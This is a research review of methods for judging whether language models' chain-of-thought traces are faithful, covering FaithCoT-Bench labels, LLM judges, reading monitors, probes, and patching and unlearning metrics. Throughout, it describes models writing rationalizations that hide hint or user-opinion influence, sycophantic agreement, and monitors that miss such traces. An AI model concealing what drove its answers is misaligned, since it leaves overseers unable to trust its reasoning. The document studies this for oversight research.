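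Readers face the same kind of limit as the behavioural detectors in the indistinguishability theorem. They must give the same verdict to two models that write the same trace, even if only one model did what the trace describes. Suppose 100 derivations are equally convincing, but 80 are faithful and 20 are rationalizations. A reader does best by calling all of them faithful, which is right 80% of the time but misses every rationalization. Readers' labels measure how well a trace meets their expectations of genuine reasoning, which is a form of plausibility. These labels are useful as a measure of faithfulness only to the extent that rationalizations look worse than faithful traces.

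This also makes patterns in the labels ambiguous. On LogiQA, the annotators judged 18% of traces for easy problems and 38% for hard ones unfaithful. This may be because models rationalize more when they can't solve a problem, but honest attempts at hard problems are also likely to contain more gaps and changes of direction.

### The argument for visible signs

Shen and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that unfaithfulness "often leaves observable traces", but they cite weak support for this. Their sources include Jacovi and Goldberg, who opposed testing faithfulness by human judgement, and *Faith and Faithfulness*, an article from the philosophy of religion journal *Faith and Philosophy*.

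Their examples are more convincing. In one question, the model had to identify the main point of a passage about the lack of guidance and proper management in public ceremonies of ancestor worship. The model wrote several steps about the need for better regulation, which point to option B, a call for stronger guidance and standardized management. It then chose option A, that well-guided ceremonies can promote traditional culture. Something other than the written steps seems to have swayed the decision, and an attentive reader can see this without access to the model.

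An imperfect sign of unfaithfulness can still be useful. For example, if 50 of 200 traces are unfaithful, and a sign appears in 40% of the unfaithful traces and 10% of the faithful ones, then it appears in 20 unfaithful and 15 faithful traces. A trace with the sign has a 57% chance of being unfaithful, up from 25%, which is reasonable grounds for suspicion. A trace without it still has an 18% chance, so the sign's absence offers little reassurance.

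Arcuschin and colleagues similarly say that most traces are faithful and informative, and that reading them is better suited to flagging unreliable outputs than to certifying outputs as correct or well justified.

The percentages in this example are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones from labels that annotators assigned by looking for the signs. Shen and colleagues plan to do that check in future work, using tools that examine the model's internal states.

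### How an LLM judge works

Shen and colleagues publish a prompt that gives an LLM judge the role of "Faithfulness Auditor". The prompt defines faithfulness, states that a trace with errors can still be faithful, and describes post-hoc rationalization and spurious reasoning. The judge reads the question and the trace, then returns a code for unfaithful, faithful or uncertain, with a short explanation.

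This judge, which they credit to Arcuschin and colleagues, rates the trace as a whole. Another kind of judge checks whether each step is sound, so it is more likely to treat an honest mistake as unfaithful.

The definitions in the LLM judge's prompt closely follow those in the annotators' instructions, so the judge's agreement with the human labels is mainly evidence that it can apply the same rules to the same text. If the judge and the annotators both accept a rationalization as faithful, the judge is scored as correct. LLM judges did better than other detectors on FaithCoT-Bench, possibly in part because of these shared rules.

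Small details of the prompt's wording could also matter. Under the prompt, the judge should answer "uncertain" if it cannot confidently identify any unfaithful behaviour. A judge that followed this literally would label a flawless trace "uncertain" instead of "faithful".

*C2-Faith* (2026) tested judges on traces in which the experimenters had planted errors at known positions or deleted steps. The judges were much worse at locating an error than at noticing that there was one, and they systematically overrated the completeness of traces with missing steps. The overrating is particularly concerning because step skipping was the sign that human annotators reported most often. However, the benchmark defines faithfulness as whether a trace supports its answer, so its labels concern the quality of the argument, not how the model reached the answer.

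Fluent reasoning can also make a judge accept a wrong answer, as weak judges frequently did in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026). Strong judges made some good use of the reasoning as evidence, but traces that merely looked high-quality misled them too. These judges could at least try to check independently whether an answer was correct, whereas a judge of faithfulness has no comparable check.

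Asking a judge for its reasons does not reliably reveal what influenced its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reviews earlier findings that judges favour answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own writing. In its own experiments with planted cues, judges often failed to acknowledge the cues that affected their verdicts, more so on a creative writing dataset than on a factual one. A judge's explanation can therefore be unfaithful in the same way as the trace it is rating.

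### Can readers tell which steps matter?

To say that an answer came from the written steps, a reader needs some idea of which steps influenced it. People find this difficult in long traces. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants looking for reasoning errors focused on different things, such as the initial plan, key assumptions or signs of repetition. Many found the traces too long and repetitive. Several lost track of how the premises connected to the conclusions when the model corrected itself or branched off, and some resorted to searching the web or comparing the steps with what they already knew.

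Participants in the study by Levy and colleagues identified influential sentences only slightly more often than they would have by guessing, even though the test was fairly generous. The researchers avoided misleading options and showed what the model would have written without the crucial sentence.

Du and colleagues asked AI readers a similar question and used their own advantage score to measure importance. Their main test used a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and its thinking mode turned off. The model answered 180 maths problems ten times each, and the researchers ran 50 continuations from every step. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the chance of the original answer by more than 10 percentage points, up or down. To limit false alarms across long traces, they looked for lasting jumps in the series of estimates instead of testing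 each step separately, and they found that about 2% of the steps qualified.

Four Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, then read the traces and rated the steps' advantage from −1 to 1. Du and colleagues also trained versions of these models on the measured values and called them critics. Even a perfect reader could not score 1 on this test, because 50 continuations give only an estimate of a step's importance. The researchers therefore calculated a noise ceiling by checking how well half of the continuations predicted labels from the other half.

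Each reader's score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across every possible cut-off. Random ratings would score about 0.02. The best untrained judge did better than that, but it reached only a ninth of the ceiling on held-out traces from the familiar problem sets and a sixth of the ceiling on a new problem set. Training helped considerably when the model's final answer was wrong, and the trained critics reached 0.28 to 0.30 on the familiar sets, roughly half the ceiling. When the answer was right, they reached only 0.065 to 0.10, against a ceiling of 0.51 to 0.64.

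The critics' most confident choices show the same contrast. This table gives the share of truly consequential steps among the top-rated 0.5%.

| Final answer | Problem sets | Trained critics | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Familiar | 0.55–0.60 | about 0.6 |
| Wrong | New | 0.55–0.72 | about 0.6 |
| Right | Familiar | 0.08–0.16 | 0.72 |
| Right | New | 0.18–0.29 | 0.56 |

The critics may have done well on traces with wrong answers partly because the consequential step in those traces is often the one that states the final answer, which a critic can find without understanding the reasoning. In traces with right answers, the consequential steps are more likely to be those where the model finds a way to solve the problem, and the critics mostly missed them.

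Larger critics did little better than small ones, which suggests that the text contains limited information about which steps mattered. But frontier models are much more capable than any reader in this experiment, so they might find more. The text does contain some information, since steps that expressed or managed uncertainty were among those that most often mattered in traces with right answers.

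This experiment measured importance, not faithfulness, but it gives reason to doubt labels that require a reader to judge causal connections. FaithCoT-Bench's annotators had to judge, from the same general kind of text, whether steps were actually connected to the answer.

In a smaller experiment, Du and colleagues gave the same Qwen model, now with thinking mode on, 100 stories about moral conflicts and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. When the prompt included no opinion, the model said the author was not in the wrong 37% of the time, and 58% of the traces contained at least one consequential step, meaning a step that noticeably changed where the reasoning was heading. When the prompt included an opinion that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of the traces contained a consequential step. The model still wrote out its reasoning,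 so a reader could miss that most of these traces had no such step.

### Nine tasks on which reading often fails

*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a 2026 ICML paper, introduces nine tasks that require a reader to learn something from a trace. Human reviewers and frontier-model monitors often did no better than chance, even after the researchers optimized the monitors' prompts. Each task includes a test on a different kind of question from the original data, because a method can do well on familiar data by picking up quirks of the dataset. No method was best on every task, but combining all of them beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks.

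An Alignment Forum post by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues describes what appears to be an earlier version of the same tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the monitor. Most of the labels come from running a model repeatedly and recording what it does. In one task, the monitor reads an unfinished trace and predicts whether the model will stop reasoning within 100 tokens. The model did stop in half of the cases, but the monitor predicted a stop in at least 93% of cases when its examples or cut-off came from a different kind of question. In another task, the monitor judges whether an answer is one the model rarely gives. The researchers say that a single trace may not contain enough information to determine this, so failure on this task may not mean that the monitor read the trace poorly.

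Neither of those tasks tests faithfulness, since an accurate trace need not reveal when it will end or how unusual its answer is. Two others come closer, because they test whether a monitor can tell if something in the prompt influenced the answer. In the user-preference task, a model judges a moral dilemma 50 times with a neutral prompt and 50 times after the user has expressed an opinion. If the opinion raises agreement by more than 30 percentage points, the traces that agree with the user count as sycophantic. Traces from dilemmas where the opinion makes almost no difference count as independent. The monitor sees one trace and has to classify it as sycophantic or independent.

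Ivanova and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying the share of sycophantic traces it catches by the share of independent traces it correctly labels independent, so guessing scores 0.25. The best monitor scored 0.825 on the moral dilemmas. On questions about whether Reddit comments were sarcastic, monitors scored around chance, partly because the cut-offs chosen on the dilemmas didn't suit the new questions.

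The labels in this task rest on evidence that the user's remark influenced the model's answers, but they don't establish what happened in each trace. As in other hint tests, some answers would have agreed with the user anyway, and the researchers adjust the scores for this. They also note that the model may be undecided until the user's remark decides the answer. The trace could then accurately describe a close decision but omit the remark that settled it.

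The researchers chose these tasks because they were hard for monitors, so the results are weak evidence of how often reading fails in general. A shorter forerunner, *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, acknowledges that having a language model read the trace is often enough for simple detection tasks.

The last of these tasks uses a Stanford professor's opinion as the hint, and its development exposed a shortcut that could affect other tests of readers. In early versions the professor could be wrong, and monitors achieved an AUROC above 0.96. They could often identify a trace that had followed the hint by checking whether its answer was correct. Ivanova and colleagues then made the professor always right, so that following the hint and reasoning independently led to the same answer. The monitor given no examples scored 0.77 on the original kind of question and 0.46 on questions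 about everyday physical tasks, on the measure where guessing scores 0.25. FaithCoT-Bench does not control for correctness in this way, although its annotators labelled traces unfaithful more than twice as often when the answer was wrong.

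## Automatic metrics scored against human labels

Readers' labels aren't ground truth, but they can show whether an automatic metric agrees with careful readers. Shen and colleagues used the FaithCoT-Bench labels to test eleven detectors, methods that classify each trace as faithful or unfaithful. In July 2026, Angdembay and colleagues reanalysed the benchmark and found that much of the metrics' apparent success came from detecting whether the answer was right.

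### Eleven detectors on the same benchmark

Two of the eleven metrics are baselines. One guesses at random, and the other uses perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to a language model. Five are editing tests, one of which shuffles the answer options instead of changing the trace. These tests usually treat an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness.

Two detectors use the model's probabilities. Answer tracing follows the probability of the final answer as the trace grows, on the assumption that it rises if the trace is faithful. Information gain measures how much more predictable the trace becomes when the question is known. The last two detectors are LLM judges, one for single steps and one for the whole trace.

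The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100. The first score column covers traces from the open models (LLaMA3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and the second covers traces from the commercial models (GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), both averaged over the four question sets. The last column gives a single result, for Gemini's traces on the biomedical questions of HLE-Bio.

| Detector | Open models | Commercial models | Gemini on HLE-Bio |
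|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 39.8 | 24.6 | 20.3 |
| Perplexity | 37.0 | – | – |
| Adding mistakes | 52.1 | 37.6 | 44.4 |
| Shuffling the options | 38.0 | 29.6 | 50.0 |
| Removing steps | 37.1 | 35.2 | 66.7 |
| Early answering | 45.4 | 36.5 | 63.2 |
| Paraphrasing | 39.1 | 40.1 | 51.7 |
| Answer tracing | 46.7 | – | – |
| Information gain | 37.7 | – | – |
| Judge of single steps | 64.0 | 45.2 | 36.7 |
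| Judge of the whole trace | 72.2 | 52.3 | 42.5 |

Shen and colleagues write that judges "consistently outperform" the alternatives. A judge has the highest F1 in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The exception is Gemini on HLE-Bio, where all five editing tests beat both judges.

That exception may rest on very few traces. The accuracy (71.4%), kappa (46.2) and F1 (66.7) reported for removing steps are consistent with a test on 14 traces. In a sample that small, missing one more unfaithful trace would lower the F1 to 54.5. The step judge's accuracy of 70.8% isn't possible with 14 traces, so the two methods may have been tested on different samples.

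Some of the judges' figures are also hard to reconcile. For GPT-4o-mini's traces on the algebra dataset AQuA, the whole-trace judge has an accuracy of 63.0% and an F1 of 54.5. With those scores, kappa can be at most 33, but the published value is 46.0. The mismatch may come from how the evaluation handled "uncertain" verdicts. The judges' lead on the open models is too large for such problems to explain, but differences of a few points mean little.

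A high F1 can also come from the base rate alone. On LLaMA's HLE-Bio traces, answer tracing had an F1 of 76.2, close to the best judge's 79.2, but its kappa was 5.4, barely better than chance. The published figures imply that it flagged 70% to 80% of the traces in a set where a similar share were unfaithful.

The base rate may also help explain why detectors scored lower on traces from the commercial models, since fewer of those traces were unfaithful. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more deceptively plausible reasoning. But suppose a detector catches 75% of unfaithful traces and wrongly flags 25% of faithful ones. Its F1 falls from 71 to 55 when the share of unfaithful traces falls from 40% to 20%, although the detector works equally well in both cases. That drop is nearly as large as the one in the table.

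Adding mistakes did best on AQuA, scoring 66.7 for LLaMA and 59.2 for Qwen. Shen and colleagues attribute this to how closely the steps in algebra depend on each other, which makes an error likely to affect the result. In factual questions, an edit often changes a step that the answer didn't need.

Later detectors need to be compared with the stronger judge. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the human labels using the model's internal computations. They claim the best results on all four question sets, but their comparison leaves out the whole-trace judge. On LLaMA's traces for the logic set LogiQA, the detector has an F1 of 60.8, while the benchmark paper reports 77.7 for that judge. On the other three sets, the detector beats the better judge by 0.5 to 2.5 points.

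### A wrong answer as a detector

Angdembay and colleagues compared several metrics with simply checking whether the final answer was wrong. This check requires the answer key, so it isn't a practical detector, but it shows how well a method could score using only the association between faithfulness and correctness.

The main comparison used 633 traces from the two open models. It covered step removal, prefix instability, and two families of metrics that examine the argument. One uses a small language model to check whether each step follows from the question and the earlier steps. The other builds a graph of which earlier steps each step relies on and measures features such as how far back the links reach.

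| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 |
| Step removal, used as intended | 0.349 |
| Step removal, reversed | 0.651 |
| Prefix instability, reversed | 0.626 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 |
| Longest link back in the premise graph | 0.543 |
| How closely the graph follows a straight line | 0.530 |

None of these metrics did as well as the answer key. The only method in the study that beat it was an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which Angdembay and colleagues added in a revision of the paper. It scored 0.782 on the full set of labelled traces. They gave the judge the question, the options and the trace, but not the correct answer, and it gave each trace a suspicion score from 0 to 100. They wrote one prompt in advance and did not tune it.

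It is easy to see where a figure like 0.696 comes from. For a yes-or-no signal, the AUROC is the average of two shares: the unfaithful traces that the signal flags and the faithful ones that it leaves alone. In the full release, 233 of the 340 unfaithful traces have wrong answers, and 682 of the 963 faithful ones have right answers:

AUROC = ½ × (233/340 + 682/963) = ½ × (0.685 + 0.708) ≈ 0.70

Any metric that responds to mistakes can therefore score fairly well on this benchmark. The judge's suspicion scores also predicted wrong answers (AUROC 0.684), so some of its success may have come from detecting errors.

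### Why step removal points the wrong way

With an AUROC of 0.349 (95% confidence interval 0.305 to 0.389), step removal gets about 65% of pairs the wrong way round.

A high score is supposed to indicate faithfulness. The mean scores show where the metric goes wrong:

| Answer | Human label | Mean step-removal score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Faithful | 0.230 |
| Wrong | Faithful | 0.371 |
| Wrong | Unfaithful | 0.397 |
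| Right | Unfaithful | 0.405 |

Traces with a right answer and faithful reasoning get the lowest scores. Angdembay and colleagues attribute this to models silently redoing the missing steps, as in the earlier example of the solver and the guesser. If they are right, the metric measures how strongly the answer depends on the text. Their explanation fits the numbers, but they didn't observe the models doing this.

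The inversion was much stronger for one of the open models (0.29) than for the other (0.43), and both were near chance on HLE-Bio. The researchers used the scores stored in the benchmark's release because the release doesn't include the code that calculated them. When they rebuilt the metric from its description and applied it to 30 traces, the new scores correlated at 0.71 with the stored ones. That suggests they understood the metric, though they didn't reproduce it exactly.

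Results in the benchmark paper hint at the same problem. Answer tracing, which also looks for changes in confidence, had a negative kappa in seven of its eight tests, meaning it agreed with the annotators less often than chance would predict.

Angdembay and colleagues also give an example of circular validation. One signal had a correlation of 0.87 with the stored step-removal scores, which would look like strong support for the signal if step removal were the standard. The same signal did no better than chance against the human labels.

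### Right and wrong answers separately

Nearly half of the pairs used to compute the overall AUROC compare a faithful trace that has a right answer with an unfaithful trace that has a wrong one. A metric can rank such a pair correctly just by detecting the wrong answer. Comparing only traces whose answers are both right or both wrong removes that advantage.

| Signal | Wrong answers | Right answers |
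|---|---|---|
| Step removal, reversed | 0.530 | 0.667 |
| Prefix instability, reversed | 0.481 | 0.659 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Number of steps | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| Longest link back in the premise graph | 0.493 | 0.562 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.679 | 0.830 |

On correct answers, a few of the algorithmic metrics work moderately well, but step removal and prefix instability do so only when their scores are reversed. Without the reversal, step removal scores 0.333. The count of unsupported steps adds little information beyond trace length, since longer traces have more unsupported steps. When the researchers used the fraction of unsupported steps instead, performance fell to chance. Step removal and prefix instability kept most of their performance after the researchers corrected for length.

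No algorithmic metric was detectably above chance on wrong answers, but the estimates are imprecise because this group had 270 traces. The interval for reversed step removal extends to 0.598, so the analysis could have missed a modest ability to separate honest mistakes from unfaithful ones. The metrics that Angdembay and colleagues could calculate for all four models showed the same pattern in the larger set.

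The judge also did worse on wrong answers, but it stayed above chance. Its average hides large differences between subjects:

| Question set | Judge on wrong answers | Judge on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.880 | 0.905 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 0.636 | 0.714 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.624 | 0.799 |
| TruthfulQA (facts) | 0.604 | 0.724 |

In algebra, the judge was almost as good on wrong answers as on right ones. Part of the overall drop comes from the mix of questions, because the judge was poor on HLE-Bio whether the answer was right or wrong, and HLE-Bio supplies 29% of the wrong answers but only 1.5% of the right ones. The judge's score also fell clearly within LogiQA and TruthfulQA, so the mix can't explain the whole drop.

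The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is also one of the benchmark's four models and generated 340 of the traces. Excluding those traces left the results almost unchanged, at 0.675 on wrong answers and 0.814 on right ones. The study did not test a stronger judge or a second prompt, so the results don't establish an upper limit on how well judges can perform.

The split is useful for diagnosis but hard to apply, because someone auditing a new answer usually doesn't know whether it is right and so can't tell which column to use.

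### What the hidden states revealed

Angdembay and colleagues then used linear probes to look for the same distinctions inside the two open models. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They fed each finished trace back into the model that wrote it and recorded each layer's hidden state at the final position. They reduced each state to 50 numbers and trained the classifier to predict the human label.

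Trying every layer and reporting the best one makes a lucky result likely. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the labels hundreds of times and searched for the best layer each time. The best result with the real labels had to beat most of the best results with shuffled labels.

| Traces | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers: AUROC of the best layer | 0.709 (p = 0.01 to 0.03) | 0.616 (p = 0.32) |
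| Right answers: AUROC of the best layer | 0.759 (p = 0.19) | 0.701 (p = 0.014) |

The probes detected unfaithfulness on wrong answers in Llama and on right answers in Qwen. When the researchers chose the layer without the test data, the probes scored 0.67 on Llama's wrong answers and 0.55 on Qwen's. The highest score in the table is for Llama's right answers, but it isn't statistically significant. Only 26 of those traces were unfaithful, and with so few, shuffled labels can also produce high scores.

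In both models, probes trained on wrong answers failed on right answers, and probes trained on right answers failed on wrong ones. Angdembay and colleagues hypothesize that unfaithful errors and rationalizations of right answers are different phenomena. The evidence is thin because it rests on one significant result per model. Traces they built with planted hints later gave some signs that Qwen also encodes the difference between faithful and unfaithful reasoning on wrong answers. If it does, the first test was too small to detect it.

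On Llama's 144 traces with wrong answers, the judge and the probe seem to have used different information, since their scores were almost uncorrelated (0.05). The AUROC was 0.599 for the judge, 0.656 for the probe, and 0.699 for the average of their scores. The average's improvement over the judge was statistically significant but could have been as small as 0.02.

These probes read the hidden state at the end of a trace, which summarises text that already exists, not the process that produced the answer. The training labels came from people who had read the same text, so a probe could succeed by detecting features of the writing that influenced the annotators. A classifier trained on the output of a small text encoder failed on these traces, which is evidence against that explanation, but a stronger encoder might have found the features.

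The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour by pushing its hidden states in the direction that the unfaithful traces shared. At the strongest setting, 22% of answers changed, compared with 8% for a random direction of the same size. They treat this only as a sanity check because they used 51 traces and one random direction.

### Were the annotators swayed by correctness?

The annotators were told to ignore correctness, but they saw the final answer, and experts can often tell when an answer is wrong. If a wrong answer made them more suspicious of the trace, some of the link between errors and unfaithfulness comes from the labelling.

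A modest bias could go a long way. Take 1,000 traces, 400 with wrong answers and 600 with right ones, and suppose that 20% of each group is really unfaithful. Correctness then carries no information about faithfulness, and its AUROC is 0.5. Now let the annotators mistake a quarter of the honest errors for unfaithful reasoning. They label 160 traces with wrong answers unfaithful, of which only 80 really are, and 120 with right answers. The AUROC of a wrong answer becomes

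½ × (160/280 + 480/720) ≈ 0.62

If they mistook half of the honest errors, it would be 0.71, about the value that Angdembay and colleagues report.

The same bias would make detectors look worse on wrong answers. Suppose a judge separates truly faithful and unfaithful traces with an AUROC of 0.83 whether the answer is right or wrong, and doesn't share the annotators' bias. With a quarter of the honest errors mislabelled, half of the "unfaithful" traces in the group with wrong answers are actually faithful, and the judge can do no better than chance on them. Its apparent AUROC there would be

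½ × 0.83 + ½ × 0.50 ≈ 0.67

The real judge scored 0.679. This doesn't show that the annotators were biased, only that a bias of plausible size could produce both findings.

Angdembay and colleagues offer three replies to the objection. The first is that the split results hold with either of the benchmark's two labels for each trace, a simple faithful-or-unfaithful label and a four-way code that combines faithfulness with correctness. But both labels come from the same annotation effort, so a bias could affect both. The labels conflict on 56 of 1,303 traces.

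Their second reply is that step removal was also inverted on the traces built with hints, which needed no annotators. All of those traces end in right answers, so they can't test whether metrics fail on wrong answers. The researchers also concede that they chose the faithful examples from problems the model could already solve, and their explanation predicts a low step-removal score for such problems.

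The third reply is that a labelling artefact wouldn't explain why a probe succeeds on wrong answers where the metrics fail. But an artefact might explain this if the probe learned the annotators' habits from traces of the text in the hidden states.

This objection applies least to the inversion on right answers, since every trace in that comparison has a right answer. However, that finding is weakened by the small number of unfaithful traces, only 74 of 363.

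### Two sets of counts

Angdembay and colleagues state that 69% of the unfaithful traces have wrong answers. The counts in the benchmark paper give 52%.

| | Benchmark paper | Public release of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, faithful | 605 | 682 |
| Right answer, unfaithful | 185 | 107 |
| Wrong answer, faithful | 189 | 281 |
| Wrong answer, unfaithful | 204 | 233 |
| All traces | 1,183 | 1,303 |
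| Unfaithful traces with wrong answers | 204 of 389 (52%) | 233 of 340 (69%) |
| AUROC of a wrong answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |

An obvious possible cause is an error in the benchmark's documentation, which swapped the four-way codes for right and wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues found the error by comparing the codes with the stored answers. Of the 681 traces that had a readable final answer and the code for faithful reasoning with a right answer, 679 had right answers. The maintainers corrected the documentation in July 2026.

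That error can't explain why the two sets of counts differ. Anyone who followed the old documentation would have found 107 of the 340 unfaithful traces on wrong answers, or 31%, which matches neither figure. The error affected only the description of the codes, not the labels.

The more likely reason is that the maintainers revised the data after the paper. The number of traces with right answers barely changed, from 790 to 789, but 78 fewer are labelled unfaithful and 77 more are labelled faithful. If these are mostly the same traces, about one in ten changed its label. The number with wrong answers grew by 121, which suggests the maintainers also added traces. The earlier labels are no longer publicly available, so nobody outside the project can check which ones changed or why.

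Traces with wrong answers are more often unfaithful than traces with right ones, both in the paper's counts (52% against 23%) and in the release (45% against 14%). A clear majority of the unfaithful traces in the release have wrong answers, but only a bare majority do in the paper's counts. With the paper's counts, using a wrong answer to predict unfaithfulness gives an AUROC of 0.64, and it is no longer clear that the answer key would beat reversed step removal.

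Angdembay and colleagues accept that the 69% depends on the release. They consider the difference in detection between right and wrong answers more durable. But that difference hasn't been tested on the earlier labels either, and it depends heavily on the unfaithful traces with right answers, the group that shrank the most. The inversion has a little more support, because the negative kappas for answer tracing come from the benchmark paper and so probably reflect the earlier labels.

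## Measurements inside the model

The adder and the recaller from the earlier example write the same trace and respond identically to every edit, so an experimenter has to examine their internal states to tell them apart. Angdembay and colleagues' probes used internal states, but they were trained on human readers' verdicts. Several other methods don't need those verdicts.

### Do the answer and the explanation depend on the same words?

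If an explanation describes how a model reached its answer, the two should depend on similar parts of the question. Parcalabescu and Frank based CC-SHAP on this idea. To measure how much "28" contributes to the answer 45, CC-SHAP hides different combinations of words in the prompt and compares the probability of 45 with and without "28". The average difference is the word's Shapley value, φ. The number of combinations doubles with each extra word, so the method tries only a random sample of them. It then converts the values into shares, with *j* standing for one word and the sum running over all of them:

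share of word *j* = φ_*j* / Σ |φ_*i*|

CC-SHAP repeats this for every word of the explanation and averages the results. The score is the cosine similarity between the answer's shares and the explanation's. It ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the two lists are proportional.

Suppose the prompt contains the note with the answer key, and the model writes the invented derivation. The shares might look like this:

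| | "17" | "28" | "Answer key: 45" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Derivation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The cosine similarity is 0.90, because the note is the main influence on both the answer and the explanation. But the derivation presents 45 as the result of column addition, which is false. CC-SHAP measures whether the answer and the explanation draw on the same input, but doesn't check what the explanation claims about that input.

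Parcalabescu and Frank tested 100 examples from each of five tasks. On e-SNLI, Mistral-7B's chains of thought scored −0.11 and its chat version's scored 0.18. LLaMA 2's chat versions also scored higher than its base versions. Among the three tasks in the main results, the highest score for chains of thought was GPT-2's 0.35 on ComVE. ComVE is a two-option test of common sense, and GPT-2 was right 49% of the time, so a model can evidently score well without being able to do the task.

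Despite this section's title, CC-SHAP uses the model's output probabilities for altered inputs and none of its internal states. The indistinguishability theorem therefore still applies, and two mechanisms that give the same probabilities for every altered input will get the same score.

### Activation patching

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, make a similar comparison with states from inside the model. Their metric, Causal Faithfulness, uses activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another. Each layer of the model has its own state for every token (a word or part of a word). For 17 + 28, the method would need three kinds of run:

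- In the clean run, the model reads 17 + 28, and the experimenter stores all of its states.
- In the corrupted run, the model reads 17 + 21, for which the right answer is 38.
- In a patched run, the model reads 17 + 21 again, but the experimenter overwrites one state with the stored one.

Suppose the probability of 45 is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.62 in the patched run. The effect of that state is 0.62 − 0.02 = 0.60. The experimenter repeats this for every layer and every token from the first changed one onwards to get a grid of effects for the answer, then makes a second grid for the explanation, averaging over its tokens. The score is the cosine similarity between the two grids.

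Yeo and colleagues tested six versions of Gemma-2, an open-weight model family from Google. These are the results for ComVE:

| Gemma-2 model | Accuracy | CC-SHAP | Causal Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 52% | 0.82 | −0.06 |
| 2B chat | 69% | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| 9B | 68% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 9B chat | 91% | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 27B | 86% | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| 27B chat | 95% | 0.76 | 0.51 |

For the smallest base model, CC-SHAP showed strong agreement between the answer and the explanation, while patching showed none. The metrics also differ on the effect of chat training. On all three tasks in the study, every chat model scores higher than its base version on Causal Faithfulness, but the largest base model scores higher than its chat version on CC-SHAP.

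Yeo and colleagues argue that CC-SHAP is the less reliable of the two because hiding words creates text unlike the text the model was trained on. To support this, they changed a few words in ComVE statements so that the right answer changed, then checked whether each method gave the changed words more weight than the rest. Patching did so in nearly 95% of cases, while Shapley values did so in only 12% of cases with the altered statements. But this test favours patching. Copying a state has no effect where the clean and corrupted runs have the same state, and at the bottom of the stack of layers the runs differ only at the changed words. Patching will therefore tend to give those words more weight regardless of how the model uses them.

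Causal Faithfulness also rises with accuracy, as the table shows. Stronger models may give more faithful explanations, but Bentham and colleagues found that an earlier faithfulness score tracked accuracy for other reasons, and Yeo and colleagues had no labels that could separate the two possibilities. Yeo and colleagues also report a positive correlation between the metric and GPT-4o's ratings of plausibility, but urge caution because the sample was small. One rating question was whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making, which GPT-4o couldn't determine from the text.

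All of these explanations came after the answer, so the study didn't test chains of thought. Like CC-SHAP, its metric is a proxy that mainly assumes an explanation is accurate if it and the answer have similar influences. The invented derivation of 45 would probably score well here too. The states that carry 45 from the note affect both the answer and the derivation, so the two grids would resemble each other.

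### Erasing a step from the weights

Deleting a step from a model's chain of thought may leave the information in that step stored in the model's weights. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore erase the information from the weights.

The experimenters split a trace into sentences and make the model unlearn them one at a time. Five training updates make the model less likely to produce the chosen sentence, while a penalty discourages changes in how it handles steps from other traces. The updates apply only to a part of the network that earlier research had linked to stored facts, and they target only content words, such as nouns and numbers, so that the model doesn't lose its ability to reason in writing. The experimenters then ask the altered model the question again, without letting it write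 a trace. They restore the original weights before moving to the next sentence.

If unlearning any one sentence changes the answer, the whole trace counts as faithful. A second score measures the importance of a single step as the drop in the probability of the original answer *y*:

score of step *i* = P(*y* | original model) − P(*y* | model without step *i*)

Tutek and colleagues tested four small open models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning reduced the probability of the target sentence by 19% to 72% on average, depending on the model and the questions. Between about 95% and 99.5% of answers to other questions from the same set did not change, and scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, barely changed. The method classified 22% to 71% of traces as faithful. It classified more traces as faithful than the adding-mistakes test did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model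 and question set.

Because one changed answer is enough, longer traces have more chances to pass by accident. For Mistral on questions about sports, each unlearned step left 94.8% of other answers unchanged, and the traces averaged about six sentences. If the answer under test were just as fragile, the chance of at least one accidental change would be

1 − 0.948⁶ ≈ 27%

The reported rate of faithful traces was 45%, so accidental answer changes could account for much of it. Tutek and colleagues note that the sports questions share a lot of knowledge, so some of the changed answers may be legitimate effects of unlearning a fact. For Phi-3 on the harder part of ARC, 99.5% of other answers stayed the same and traces had about eight sentences. The same calculation there gives a rate of only 4% from accidental changes, compared with a reported 39%.

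Unlearning can in principle distinguish the adder from the recaller, because erasing the carry would disrupt the adder's calculation but leave the recaller's stored 45 intact. The researchers avoided arithmetic, however, because facts are easier to unlearn. Also, because any step suffices, an invented trace that ends with "The answer is 45" could pass on the strength of that sentence alone. In one of the researchers' examples, unlearning the sentence that stated the answer lowered the answer's probability.

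Tutek and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.93 between how thoroughly a step was unlearned and how often the answer changed, and they take this as a sign that the traces are generally faithful. But more thorough unlearning also damages the model more, which could change more answers regardless of the trace's content.

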